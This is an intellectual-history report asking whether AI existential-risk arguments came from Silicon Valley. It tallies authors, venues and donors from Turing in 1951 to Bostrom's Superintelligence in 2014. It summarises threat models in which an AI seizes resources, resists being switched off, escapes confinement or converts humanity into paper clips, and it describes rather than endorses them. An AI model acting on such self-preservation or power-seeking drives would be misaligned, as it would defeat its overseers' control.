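# Where Cegłowski, Daub, Gebru and Torres, and Becker place the origins of AI risk arguments

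## The question and the different meanings of place

AI risk arguments are arguments that machines more capable than people could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many critics dispute them on technical grounds, and some also by describing where they came from. These critics most often name Silicon Valley, the technology industry of the San Francisco Bay Area. But Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, wrote the best-known book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), and Oxford University Press published it.

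An idea can take shape in one city and attract its money and believers in another, so two people can say it "comes from" different cities and both be right.

This report covers four critiques. Maciej Cegłowski, who works in the technology industry and lives in California, gave the talk *Superintelligence* (2016) at a web conference in Zagreb and put the text on his website, Idle Words. He finds AI risk arguments full of unwarranted assumptions and compares belief in them to a religion. In *What tech calls thinking*, a book on tech culture, Daub (2020) traces ideas that Silicon Valley presents as new to sources elsewhere, including Martin Heidegger and Ayn Rand. None of the book's seven chapter titles mentions AI.

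In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published an article in *First Monday* on what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that run from transhumanism (the project of re-engineering human beings) to longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, their thesis is that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. AGI is a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. The most recent of the four works is Becker's (2025) long work of journalism, *More Everything Forever*. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, pointed out that it opens with the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main people who developed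 the AI risk arguments.

### Four arguments, each with its own history

The AI risk argument usually combines four claims, so anyone asking about its origins has to specify which of them they mean. Cegłowski explained all four to his audience in Zagreb but used the usual names for only two.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated self-improvement, like a savings account in which the interest raises the interest rate as well as the balance. Cegłowski breaks the idea into six premises. Several are easy to accept, including the premises that thinking minds exist and that evolution has not reached the upper limit of intelligence. The argument depends more on his last two premises, that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and that it would use that speed to redesign itself repeatedly. In his caricature,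 a robot built to tell jokes does this over a weekend while its designers are at home.

An intelligence explosion requires each redesign to come faster than the last. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24, so within two years the machine would go through as many generations as physics allows. If each improvement instead takes as long to find as the last, or longer, the total keeps growing and there is no explosion.

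The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A chemist's talent, for example, doesn't determine whether she spends her career on vaccines or poisons. The thesis is about what is possible, so someone can accept that intelligence alone would not give a machine good goals without thinking that an intelligent machine would probably have bad ones. Cegłowski's version, that "even very complex beings can have simple motivations", is narrower, because the thesis also allows for complicated goals. He uses the standard example of the paper-clip maximizer, an imaginary machine that can talk intelligently about Shakespeare but will still turn its listener into paper clips.

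Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A woman saving to open a bakery and her brother saving to sail round the world want different lives, but both want money, good health and no trouble with the police. Cegłowski does not use the term, but his sixth premise, that an AI will try to improve itself whatever its goals, is a case of it. The paper-clip machine that kills people for the iron in their blood, without malice, is another.

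Value fragility is the claim that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could lose nearly everything people care about, much as using salt instead of sugar ruins a cake even if the rest of the recipe is followed exactly. Cegłowski compares the worry to the genie of folklore, who grants a wish literally and leaves the wisher sorry. Value fragility goes further than orthogonality, the claim that a machine might have any goal. A person could accept orthogonality and still hope that roughly human goals would lead to a roughly good future, which value fragility denies.

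Together, these claims form an argument that a machine could become powerful quickly, and that we could not infer its goals from its power. Most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, and goals that were nearly right would not be good enough. People can reject one claim and keep the others. For example, someone who expects AI to improve slowly may still worry about what goals it will have. The claims can also have different origins, so "AI risk came from Silicon Valley" might be true of one and false of another, depending on who first wrote each one down and where.

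### Criticism by way of history

A genealogical critique criticizes a belief through its history, including who first held it, in what setting and for what motives. Suppose a man is convinced that a milkshake diet works, and a friend points out that he got the idea from an advertisement by the company that sells the milkshakes. She has given him a reason to reconsider, though she has made no claim about nutrition. How good that reason is and whether she has the history right are separate questions.

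Cegłowski draws a related distinction between an inside view and an outside view. In his example, people in robes come to the door with an irrefutable case that a UFO is on its way. Someone taking the inside view weighs their case on its merits, while someone taking the outside view notices the robes and the remote compound and concludes that they are a cult. The outside view overlaps with genealogical critique but differs from it, because the robes are evidence about present believers, not the first ones. Much of Cegłowski's "outside argument" concerns a still later stage, the effect of the belief on the people who hold it.

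Gebru and Torres come closer to the pure form. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls the acronym "a term of intellectual history". But they mainly criticize the wish to build AGI, and they treat the fear of AGI as related to it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres argued that the people who want to rush ahead and the people who expect doom share one background worldview. A history of the wish to build AGI is not necessarily a history of the four arguments above, though the two could involve many of the same people.

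### Formulation, uptake and five meanings of place

The formulation of an argument is its first written statement in recognisable form, which has an author and a date. Its uptake is everything that happens afterwards, sometimes over decades, including who funds it, who reads and spreads it, which institutions adopt it and what jobs it creates.

Much of what people say about Silicon Valley and AI risk is about where the arguments were accepted, which doesn't show where they began. Cegłowski told his audience that Bostrom's argument had persuaded Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires", though Hawking was a Cambridge physicist and not part of Silicon Valley. Boing Boing's summary of the talk, *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), calls Bostrom's scenario "beloved in Silicon Valley". In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile reply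 to Gebru and Torres, Brennan describes the seven movements as beliefs "popular in Silicon Valley".

The possessive is harder to interpret. Becker's subtitle includes "Silicon Valley's Crusade", and *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, a Science News review of his book, describes the target as "Silicon Valley's vision of the future". This can mean that people in Silicon Valley thought of the vision or that they now hold it, and a reader with no other information will probably assume both.

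"Where" is ambiguous even for a single text. It can refer to the author's location, the employing institution, the publication venue, the funder or the audience. Take an invented essay on the dangers of ships that steer themselves:

| Meaning of place | The invented essay | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's location | She lives in Lisbon | Letters, interviews, biographies |
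| Employing institution | A university in Toronto pays her to teach online | The affiliation under her name |
| Publication venue | A journal with its office in Amsterdam | The imprint |
| Funder | A shipping family's foundation in Singapore | Acknowledgements, grant records |
| Audience | Insurance lawyers in London | Sales, citations, records of who discussed it |

A critic who calls the essay a product of Singapore shipping money is right about the funder, and the fact that the author has never been to Singapore doesn't refute this. The author's location, her employer and the journal mostly help explain how the argument was formulated, while the audience helps explain its uptake. Money can help explain either, depending on when it arrived. A grant that paid for the writing helped produce the essay, but a donation ten years later to an institute that promotes its conclusions can affect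 only their uptake.

### Three uses of "Silicon Valley"

"Silicon Valley" is ambiguous as well. It can mean a region, either the strip of towns south of San Francisco or, loosely, the whole Bay Area. Cegłowski uses it this way when he complains that California has the highest poverty rate in the United States although it is "home to Silicon Valley". It can also mean an industry, which extends well outside the region. Jeff Bezos, who built Amazon in Seattle, appears beside Musk and Sam Altman on the publisher's page for Becker's book. DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, began in London.

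A place name can also refer to a style of thought. A well-known example is "Californian ideology", from Barbrook and Cameron's (1995) essay *The Californian Ideology*, which was sent to an internet mailing list in December 1995. They described a mixture of San Francisco bohemianism and Silicon Valley's high-tech business. It combined the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies with the ambition of young entrepreneurs through a deep faith in the liberating power of information technology. The essay was mainly about computer networks and free markets, not dangerous machines.

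Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, read Barbrook and Cameron as arguing that a global change had begun on the West Coast. Barbrook held to this in a later interview, *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), saying that this mixture of hippie culture and neoliberalism could only have appeared in California in the 1990s and that nobody could imagine Boston inventing it. But he and Cameron thought people could hold the ideology without living in California, just as a Chicago School economist can spend a whole career in Chile. In 1995 they already saw it all over the United States, and they mocked Europeans for copying it, including academics and artists who imitated the West Coast's Extropians, an organised group of libertarian transhumanists.

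Their own essay shows that a text can be tied to several places, and that its subject is not evidence of where it was written. Barbrook told Schneider that he and Andy Cameron wrote it while setting up a master's course at the University of Westminster in London, and that they were too busy that year to do any research in the Bay Area. They worked from books, magazines and the internet. *Mute*, a London arts and politics magazine, printed it first. It then took off on the mailing list Nettime, which had many American members but was, in his words, "very European". Years later, at a conference at a Californian university, Barbrook discovered that the essay was on the reading list there. So the essay was about California and eventually had readers there, but Barbrook and Cameron, their employer and their first publisher were all in London.

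Torres uses "Silicon Valley" in this way too. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls the outlook in which superintelligent machines carry posthuman life across the universe "the worldview of Silicon Valley", and offers "techno-utopianism" as another name for it. The list of founding documents includes four pieces by Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. His inclusion looks like a mistake if "Silicon Valley" names a region, but not if it names a style of thought.

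### A fair test

To test these critics' claims fairly, one has to identify from their own words which meaning of place each critic asserts, and check only that meaning. "Beloved in Silicon Valley" is a claim about audience. Donations, hiring and executives' public statements can support it or count against it, but Bostrom's post at Oxford can't do either. "Invented in Silicon Valley" would be a claim about formulation. To check it, one has to find the earliest recognisable statement of a particular argument and see where its author lived and worked at the time, regardless of what Elon Musk said about the argument later.

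The thesis on DAIR's page needs different evidence again. It would be weakened if no line of descent could be found from the eugenicists to the people who set out to build AGI. Because "Anglo-American" refers to two countries, and the twentieth-century tradition in question mostly predates the name "Silicon Valley", showing that nobody wrote the core arguments in California wouldn't count against the thesis.

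Claims about a style of thought are the hardest to test. If any text with the right outlook counts as Silicon Valley's, then whether it was written in Oxford or Palo Alto is not evidence for or against the claim. Some of what Torres writes can still be checked. For example, a good survey could show that Torres is wrong to say nearly everyone in the Valley holds the worldview. The choice of name can't be tested this way. A critic may call an outlook Californian because Californians made it famous, as long as nobody then cites the name as evidence that Californians thought of it first.

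## Who wrote the core arguments, where they worked and where they published, 1951 to 2014

Eleven works develop the AI risk argument, from its first sketches to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Authors working in the Bay Area wrote two, both published in 2008. Authors with British addresses wrote five, including three by Bostrom. Other people would choose different works, and some reasonable lists give the Bay Area a larger share.

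The early works are mostly about machines outpacing the people who built them. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told radio listeners that thinking machines would soon surpass us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) worried about machines that take instructions literally and work too fast for anyone to step in. In his example, a factory owner programs his factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped.

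The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and wrote that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be anyone's tool and that its makers could not keep it confined.

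After 2000 the arguments were mainly about goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave a near-book-length design for a machine that would stay benevolent while improving itself. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a superintelligence may become unstoppable, so its designers have to give it human-friendly motives from the start. That paper includes the paper-clip machine that Cegłowski described in Zagreb. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, combined the worries about goals and speed.

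The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and brought the core arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Year | Work | Argument | Author | Location and employer | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
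| c. 1951 | *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* | Machines outstrip people and take control | Turing | Manchester; University of Manchester | BBC radio, Manchester studio |
| 1960 | *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* | Literal pursuit of a badly stated goal | Wiener | Cambridge, Massachusetts; MIT | *Science*, after a lecture in Chicago |
| 1965 | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Intelligence explosion | Good | Oxford and Berkshire; Trinity College and Atlas Computer Laboratory (first draft: United States) | *Advances in Computers*, Academic Press, New York |
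| 1993 | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Intelligence explosion; confinement fails | Vinge | San Diego; San Diego State University | NASA symposium in Ohio |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | How a machine's goals could go wrong, and a design to prevent it | Yudkowsky | Atlanta; SIAI | SIAI's website |
| 2003 | *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Initial goals decide the outcome | Bostrom | Oxford; Oxford University | Conference volume |
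| 2008 | *The Basic AI Drives* | Instrumental convergence | Omohundro | Palo Alto; Self-Aware Systems | Proceedings of a conference in Memphis, IOS Press |
| 2008 | *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* | Intelligence explosion combined with alien goals | Yudkowsky | Palo Alto; SIAI | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press |
| 2010 | *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* | Intelligence explosion, premise by premise | Chalmers | Canberra; Australian National University | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
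| 2012 | *The Superintelligent Will* | Orthogonality; instrumental convergence | Bostrom | Oxford; FHI | *Minds and Machines* |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | All four combined | Bostrom | Oxford; FHI | Oxford University Press |

SIAI is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. FHI is the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. For the works by Bostrom, Omohundro and Chalmers, the table lists the affiliations and venues that people usually give, which is weaker evidence than a title page.

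*The '51 Society*, to which Turing lectured, was a BBC Home Service discussion programme named after its first year on air. The BBC made it in Manchester, with several of the university's professors as regular panellists, and broadcast it to the general public. The Turing Archive's entry for his typescripts, *AMT/B/4*, describes a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester, which could suggest a university club.

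### Good's paper, one meaning of place at a time

Later authors often refer to Good's paper. Vinge quoted its central passage at length. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues open *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by crediting Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, although their institute was by then in the Bay Area.

The reference website History of Information, in its entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, maps the paper to Oxford. This matches the byline, where Good gave his addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton in Berkshire. The dates fit Oxford less well. Good finished his first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. According to his curriculum vitae (Good, 2004), he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analysis, an American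 defence-research organisation, from 1962 to 1964, and took up the two British posts in 1964. He also thanked Mrs. Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for the typing.

The author was probably in the United States for most or all of the writing, and in England by the time the paper came out. The author's employer also changed, from an American defence contractor to an Oxford college and a British government laboratory. The byline does not indicate the American period.

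The venue was a scholarly series, *Advances in Computers*, which Academic Press published in New York.

Good did not name a funder. The best guess is the Institute for Defense Analysis, which employed both him and his typist and did most of its work for the American government. This guess is based on their employment, and a grant record would be better evidence.

Good presented this material in California before he published it in New York. According to his opening note, he based the paper on two talks. He gave the first in October 1962 in Los Angeles, at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California's Neuropsychiatric Institute, and the second in January 1963 to engineers at the winter meetings of the IEEE, their professional body. But Los Angeles is more than 300 miles from Silicon Valley, and people who study brains and communication are a different audience from technology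 investors.

It is less clear whether either audience heard about the intelligence explosion. The published version of Good's January talk is titled *The Relevance of Semantics to the Economical Construction of an Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the 1965 paper is also about memory, meaning and networks of artificial neurons, and the famous passage is a few lines near the beginning. He may have said those lines in Los Angeles or added them only to the written version.

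He had in any case written about the subject before. Where he introduces the explosion he refers readers to three of his own earlier pieces:

- a 1951 review, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, of a book by D. R. Hartree;
- a 1959 research report for IBM at Yorktown Heights, New York;
- an essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that he edited in 1962.

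Good was working for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, when the review came out. If the review contains the argument in recognisable form, the formulation is British and fourteen years older than the date usually cited. It would also date from the same year as Turing's talk, which would not be a great coincidence. During the war Good was a statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, first under Turing and later under the mathematician Max Newman, who was one of the regular panellists on *The '51 Society*. Good taught at Manchester from 1945 to 1948.

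The five meanings point to Oxford, Berkshire, New York, Los Angeles and wherever in the United States Good was living when he wrote the draft, but none points to Silicon Valley.

### Counting by author and by venue

Based on where each author was when the work appeared, five of the eleven rows are British (Turing, Good and Bostrom's three) and two are from the Bay Area. Two more are American but from outside California, since Wiener was at MIT and Yudkowsky spent 2001 in Atlanta. Vinge was in San Diego, far from Silicon Valley, and Chalmers was in Canberra, although he also taught in New York for part of the year. If Good is counted in the United States, where he wrote his draft, there are four British rows, three American rows from outside California and still two from the Bay Area.

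If "Silicon Valley" is used loosely to mean California, Vinge joins Omohundro and the later Yudkowsky, which raises the count from two to three of eleven.

None of the works was first published in the Bay Area. Four first appeared in Britain, one on the BBC, one in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and two from Oxford University Press. Four appeared in the United States, one in *Science*, one in the New York series that carried Good's paper, one at the Ohio symposium where Vinge presented, and one on SIAI's website when Yudkowsky was in Atlanta. Dutch publishers produced the conference proceedings containing Omohundro's paper and the journal *Minds and Machines*. Bostrom's 2003 paper appeared in the proceedings of an international conference organisation and is hard to assign to a city.

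Vinge's article nearly breaks the pattern, because it had a Bay Area readership within the year. Vinge, a professor in San Diego, wrote it for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, in Ohio, and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and NASA published it in the proceedings. That winter, a slightly changed version ran in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine from Sausalito, just across the Golden Gate from San Francisco. Many more people interested in computers would have read the magazine than the proceedings.

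Where a paper was published is weaker evidence of where its ideas took shape than where its author worked. A Dutch company published the conference proceedings that include Omohundro's paper, but that doesn't suggest he developed his ideas in Amsterdam. Yudkowsky's chapter is a better example. He worked in Palo Alto, and the chapter appeared in a book that Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković for a press in Oxford. Both critics and defenders of the claim that these arguments came from Silicon Valley can cite this row accurately.

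### The Bay Area rows

Omohundro lived in Palo Alto and worked there at his own company, Self-Aware Systems. Bostrom drew on Omohundro's paper when he set out instrumental convergence in 2012, which brought the argument into the Oxford literature and then into *Superintelligence*. The usual source for instrumental convergence therefore comes from Silicon Valley in the strictly geographical sense.

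Omohundro's paper may not be the earliest source for instrumental convergence. In April 2001 Yudkowsky posted the contents list of a draft, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and one of the headings was "Convergent subgoals". The finished version from June gives the now-familiar example of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing material, exterminating humanity along the way. This is a case of instrumental convergence, seven years before Omohundro's paper, though Omohundro worked the idea out much more systematically. Yudkowsky attributed the scenario to an imaginary sceptic, which suggests that he expected readers to have met something like it. If the credit goes strictly to the first written statement, it goes to Yudkowsky in Atlanta rather than Omohundro in Palo Alto, or perhaps to an even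 earlier source.

The evidence points to Atlanta for *Creating Friendly AI*, although its recommended citation now reads "San Francisco, CA, June 15". That citation comes from a later reissue, which also carries the institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Declan McCullagh interviewed Yudkowsky for *Wired* in the spring of 2001, and McCullagh's (2001) *Making HAL Your Pal* describes a 21-year-old "who lives in Atlanta". SIAI moved to Silicon Valley only in 2005. The reissue of Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also gives San Francisco, though the text predates the move. Most likely, somebody at the institute gave the whole back catalogue one address. Counting by the citations gives three Bay Area works out of eleven, one of them by mistake.

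There is no such doubt about the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter. Its draft of 31 August 2006, which survives in a Korean translation, gives "Palo Alto, California" under the institute's name.

Some of the readers were already in the Bay Area in 2001. Yudkowsky's previous long paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, was "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering" in May 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Foresight Institute was a Bay Area organisation that promoted nanotechnology. Its chairman, K. Eric Drexler, and Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, each wrote one of the two endorsements at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. University researchers were much less interested. One told McCullagh that the essay was "worthless speculation", and Alon Halevy of the University of Washington said he was not at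 all concerned about whether AI would be friendly.

Chalmers's paper has a Bay Area connection that the table doesn't show. He wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York had spurred him to think further about the subject, and SIAI, a Californian organisation, ran the summit. SIAI therefore influenced the formulation that Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, published in a British journal.

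### How the choice of works changes the count

Removing works from the list changes the Bay Area's share only a little. Turing and Wiener are the obvious ones to drop, because it is hard to show that later authors learned the arguments from them. In the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, the writer was struck by how strongly some of Wiener's passages overlapped with discussions on the site. People are not usually struck by an overlap with a source they already know, so Wiener seems to have anticipated the later arguments rather than influenced them. Without him and Turing, the Bay Area has two of the nine remaining works. If the list starts in 2001, it has two of seven. If people are counted instead of works, it has two of eight authors, with Yudkowsky counted by his later address.

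Adding works to the list can change the Bay Area's share more. Vinge credited Drexler with predicting superhuman machines that would threaten the human status quo, and with proposing that people confine them. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986, the year he co-founded the Foresight Institute. *Value Is Fragile*, a blog post that Yudkowsky wrote in the Bay Area in 2009, is the standard statement of value fragility and arguably deserves a row more than some works that have one. With these two works and the paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues added, the Bay Area has five of fourteen works, a little over a third. SIAI and its circle wrote a great deal after 2005, so lengthening the list increases California's share.

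The list could also start before 1951. Wiener credited Samuel Butler with early predictions that machines might take control of mankind. Butler, an English novelist, published his first piece on the subject in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, while farming sheep there.

Counting by argument supports the Silicon Valley story more than counting by work does. The clearest case against the story is the intelligence explosion, because Good published that argument before the region was called Silicon Valley. Bostrom named orthogonality in Oxford, though Yudkowsky was already arguing in Atlanta in 2001 that selfishness is a product of evolution and that a machine need not have it. Omohundro wrote the standard statement of instrumental convergence and Yudkowsky wrote that of value fragility, both while in the Bay Area. A critic could therefore make a good case that two of the four arguments took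 their present form there. The main evidence against that case is Yudkowsky's 2001 text and Wiener's discussion of machines that follow instructions literally.

### The Extropians mailing list

Some of these ideas developed in conversation before anyone published them, and it is harder to say where those conversations took place than where the ideas were published. The most important venue in the 1990s was the mailing list of the Extropians, the libertarian transhumanists whom Barbrook accused European academics of imitating.

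Max More, the founder of Extropianism, grew up in England as Max O'Connor and took his first degree at Oxford. In the late 1980s he moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California. He and Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an Extropy Institute and a mailing list followed in the early 1990s. Extropianism is therefore Californian in origin, but it began in Southern California, and an Oxford graduate had the largest part in it. More's move from Oxford to Los Angeles also makes it hard to classify transhumanist ideas as either English or Californian.

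Members of the list could write from anywhere. Bostrom took part in the 1990s as a doctoral student at the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and met Brian Atkins, with whom he founded SIAI, on the list. On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced the first version of "Friendly AI" from Atlanta. The next day Eugene Leitl forwarded McCullagh's *Wired* article from a university address in Munich, with the city's coordinates in his signature. Arctic Fox's (2001) *Re*, a reply signed "Paul", followed a few hours later from an account with a British-sounding provider, though an e-mail address is poor evidence of where someone lives.

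The list's founder and organisers were Californian, but its authors and readers were scattered and mostly wrote in English.

The list also makes it hard to separate the development of the arguments from their reception, because its members read the text early. Yudkowsky called the April version an "open commentary" draft and asked for comments, but warned members to check the frequently asked questions first because he had already heard so many of them. The official release followed two months later. Some of the objections he answers in it presumably came from subscribers, and identifying those would require comparing the two versions with the list's archive. Atlanta is the correct location for Yudkowsky, but some of the thinking in *Creating Friendly AI* may have come from people in several countries.

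### LessWrong

LessWrong, the blog that Yudkowsky started in 2009, is also hard to assign to one place. The rationalist community that grew up around it is centred in the Bay Area, but a website has no formal place of publication, its contributors live in many countries, and most of them were never paid by an employer to post.

Yudkowsky was living in the Bay Area and working for SIAI when he wrote *Value Is Fragile*. He posted it in January 2009 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at a university in Virginia. FHI in Oxford sponsored the blog. LessWrong had not yet opened. The post later moved there with the rest of his writing, and most people who read it now assume it first appeared there.

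## How the arguments gained backers in Silicon Valley, 2000 to 2015

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded SIAI near Atlanta on 27 July 2000 to build a superhuman machine, and the Atkinses provided the first funding. SIAI's stated purpose on its tax form was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to Timelines, Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. SIAI started accepting donations on 8 April 2001, ten days before he released the draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, so new donors can't have paid for much of the writing.

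SIAI moved to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005. In a fundraising drive that began that December, Peter Thiel, a local venture capitalist who had co-founded the payments company PayPal, matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Judging by these dates, Thiel's money didn't bring SIAI to California, but being there probably helped SIAI find him.

The next year SIAI started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI, first held at Stanford University. Singularity University, which bought the conference in 2012, credits Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with founding it, but Kurzweil was the university's chancellor and its press release leaves out Yudkowsky. Of the seven Summits held up to 2012, five were in the Bay Area, where SIAI and Thiel were based, and two were in New York.

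### Who paid for FHI

FHI opened in Oxford in 2005, the year SIAI moved to California, but the two had different funders. James Martin, an English author and IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford University more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for a few people to work at FHI for three years. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though he warns that the details are hazy.

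Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Oxford school that Martin endowed, 20 per cent to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. Sandberg worked at FHI almost from the start and warns that his history is not unbiased. His breakdown also can't be complete, because he describes a project on human enhancement that the European Union funded and a set of American grants in 2015. Even so, the omissions would have to be very large for Silicon Valley to have been the main funder of FHI's first decade.

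Bostrom began *Superintelligence* in 2009 as a book about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011. Demis Hassabis of the London company DeepMind spoke there, so at least one person building AI could have read the argument more than three years before the book was published.

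### Tallinn, Musk and OpenAI

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to develop Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, in 2014. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his total contributions as $1,631,447, about $4,000 more than the Thiel Foundation's. Whether this counts as Silicon Valley money depends on the definition, since Estonian programmers built Skype but eBay, a company in San Jose, bought it in 2005.

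Judging by the public order of events, Elon Musk came to the subject through Bostrom's book. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to FLI, then based around Boston. FLI used the money for research grants, including $1.8 million to researchers at FHI in the first round. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for work on AI safety, which is true only if Thiel's support for SIAI over the previous nine years doesn't count as major.

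Sam Altman, who ran the Bay Area start-up investor Y Combinator, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. In December 2015 he and Musk announced OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that set out to build AGI and make it safe. Thiel and other backers together pledged $1 billion. A critic in 2016 would have seen a Berkeley institute, a San Francisco laboratory and several famous investors, but could easily have missed an English donor who had died in 2013.

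| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | James Martin | Oxford University | More than £70 million, a small part of it for FHI | Ough |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel | SIAI | Up to $100,000 | Timelines |
| 2006 to 2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | FHI | £1.3 million | Sandberg |
| About 2010 | Thiel | SIAI | $250,000 in a year | SIAI, in an interview |
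| 2012 to 2014 | Martin's school at Oxford | FHI | £1.2 million | Sandberg |
| 2013 to 2016 | Amlin | FHI | £0.9 million | Sandberg |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | FHI | £760,000 | Sandberg |
| January 2015 | Musk | FLI | $10 million | FLI |
| 2015 | FLI | FHI researchers | $1.8 million | Sandberg |
| Total to April 2026 | Thiel Foundation | SIAI, later MIRI | $1,627,000 | MIRI |
| Total to April 2026 | Tallinn | SIAI, later MIRI | $1,631,447 | MIRI |

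Thiel probably made another gift in between. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a longevity website and not a strong source, reports that he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007.

### Donations beside publication dates

A donation can't explain a text written before it was made. Thiel made the earliest documented gift from a Silicon Valley fortune to SIAI or FHI, in the winter of 2005 to 2006. Six of the eleven works that develop the core arguments appeared before that gift, and all eleven appeared before Musk's gift to FLI. The table below also includes *Value Is Fragile*.

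| Work | Date | Silicon Valley money on record before it |
|---|---|---|
| The works by Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge | c. 1951 to 1993 | None found |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | 2001 | None found |
| Bostrom's paper-clip paper | 2003 | None found |
| Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Draft 2006, published 2008 | Thiel's first gift to SIAI, Yudkowsky's employer |
| *The Basic AI Drives* | 2008 | None found for Omohundro or his company |
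| *Value Is Fragile* | 2009 | Thiel's gifts to SIAI |
| Chalmers's paper | 2010 | Indirect: the Summit that prompted it had Thiel's support |
| *The Superintelligent Will* | 2012 | None found, but FHI had unnamed private donors |
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | None found, but FHI had unnamed private donors |

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky wrote his chapter before Thiel's money arrived. The surviving draft is from August 2006, six months after Thiel's first matching drive ended, but Timelines dates Yudkowsky's work for the book to 2005. If he wrote most of it then, he finished before the money arrived. *Value Is Fragile* is a better example for the critics, since Yudkowsky wrote it while working at an institute that Thiel had been supporting for three years.

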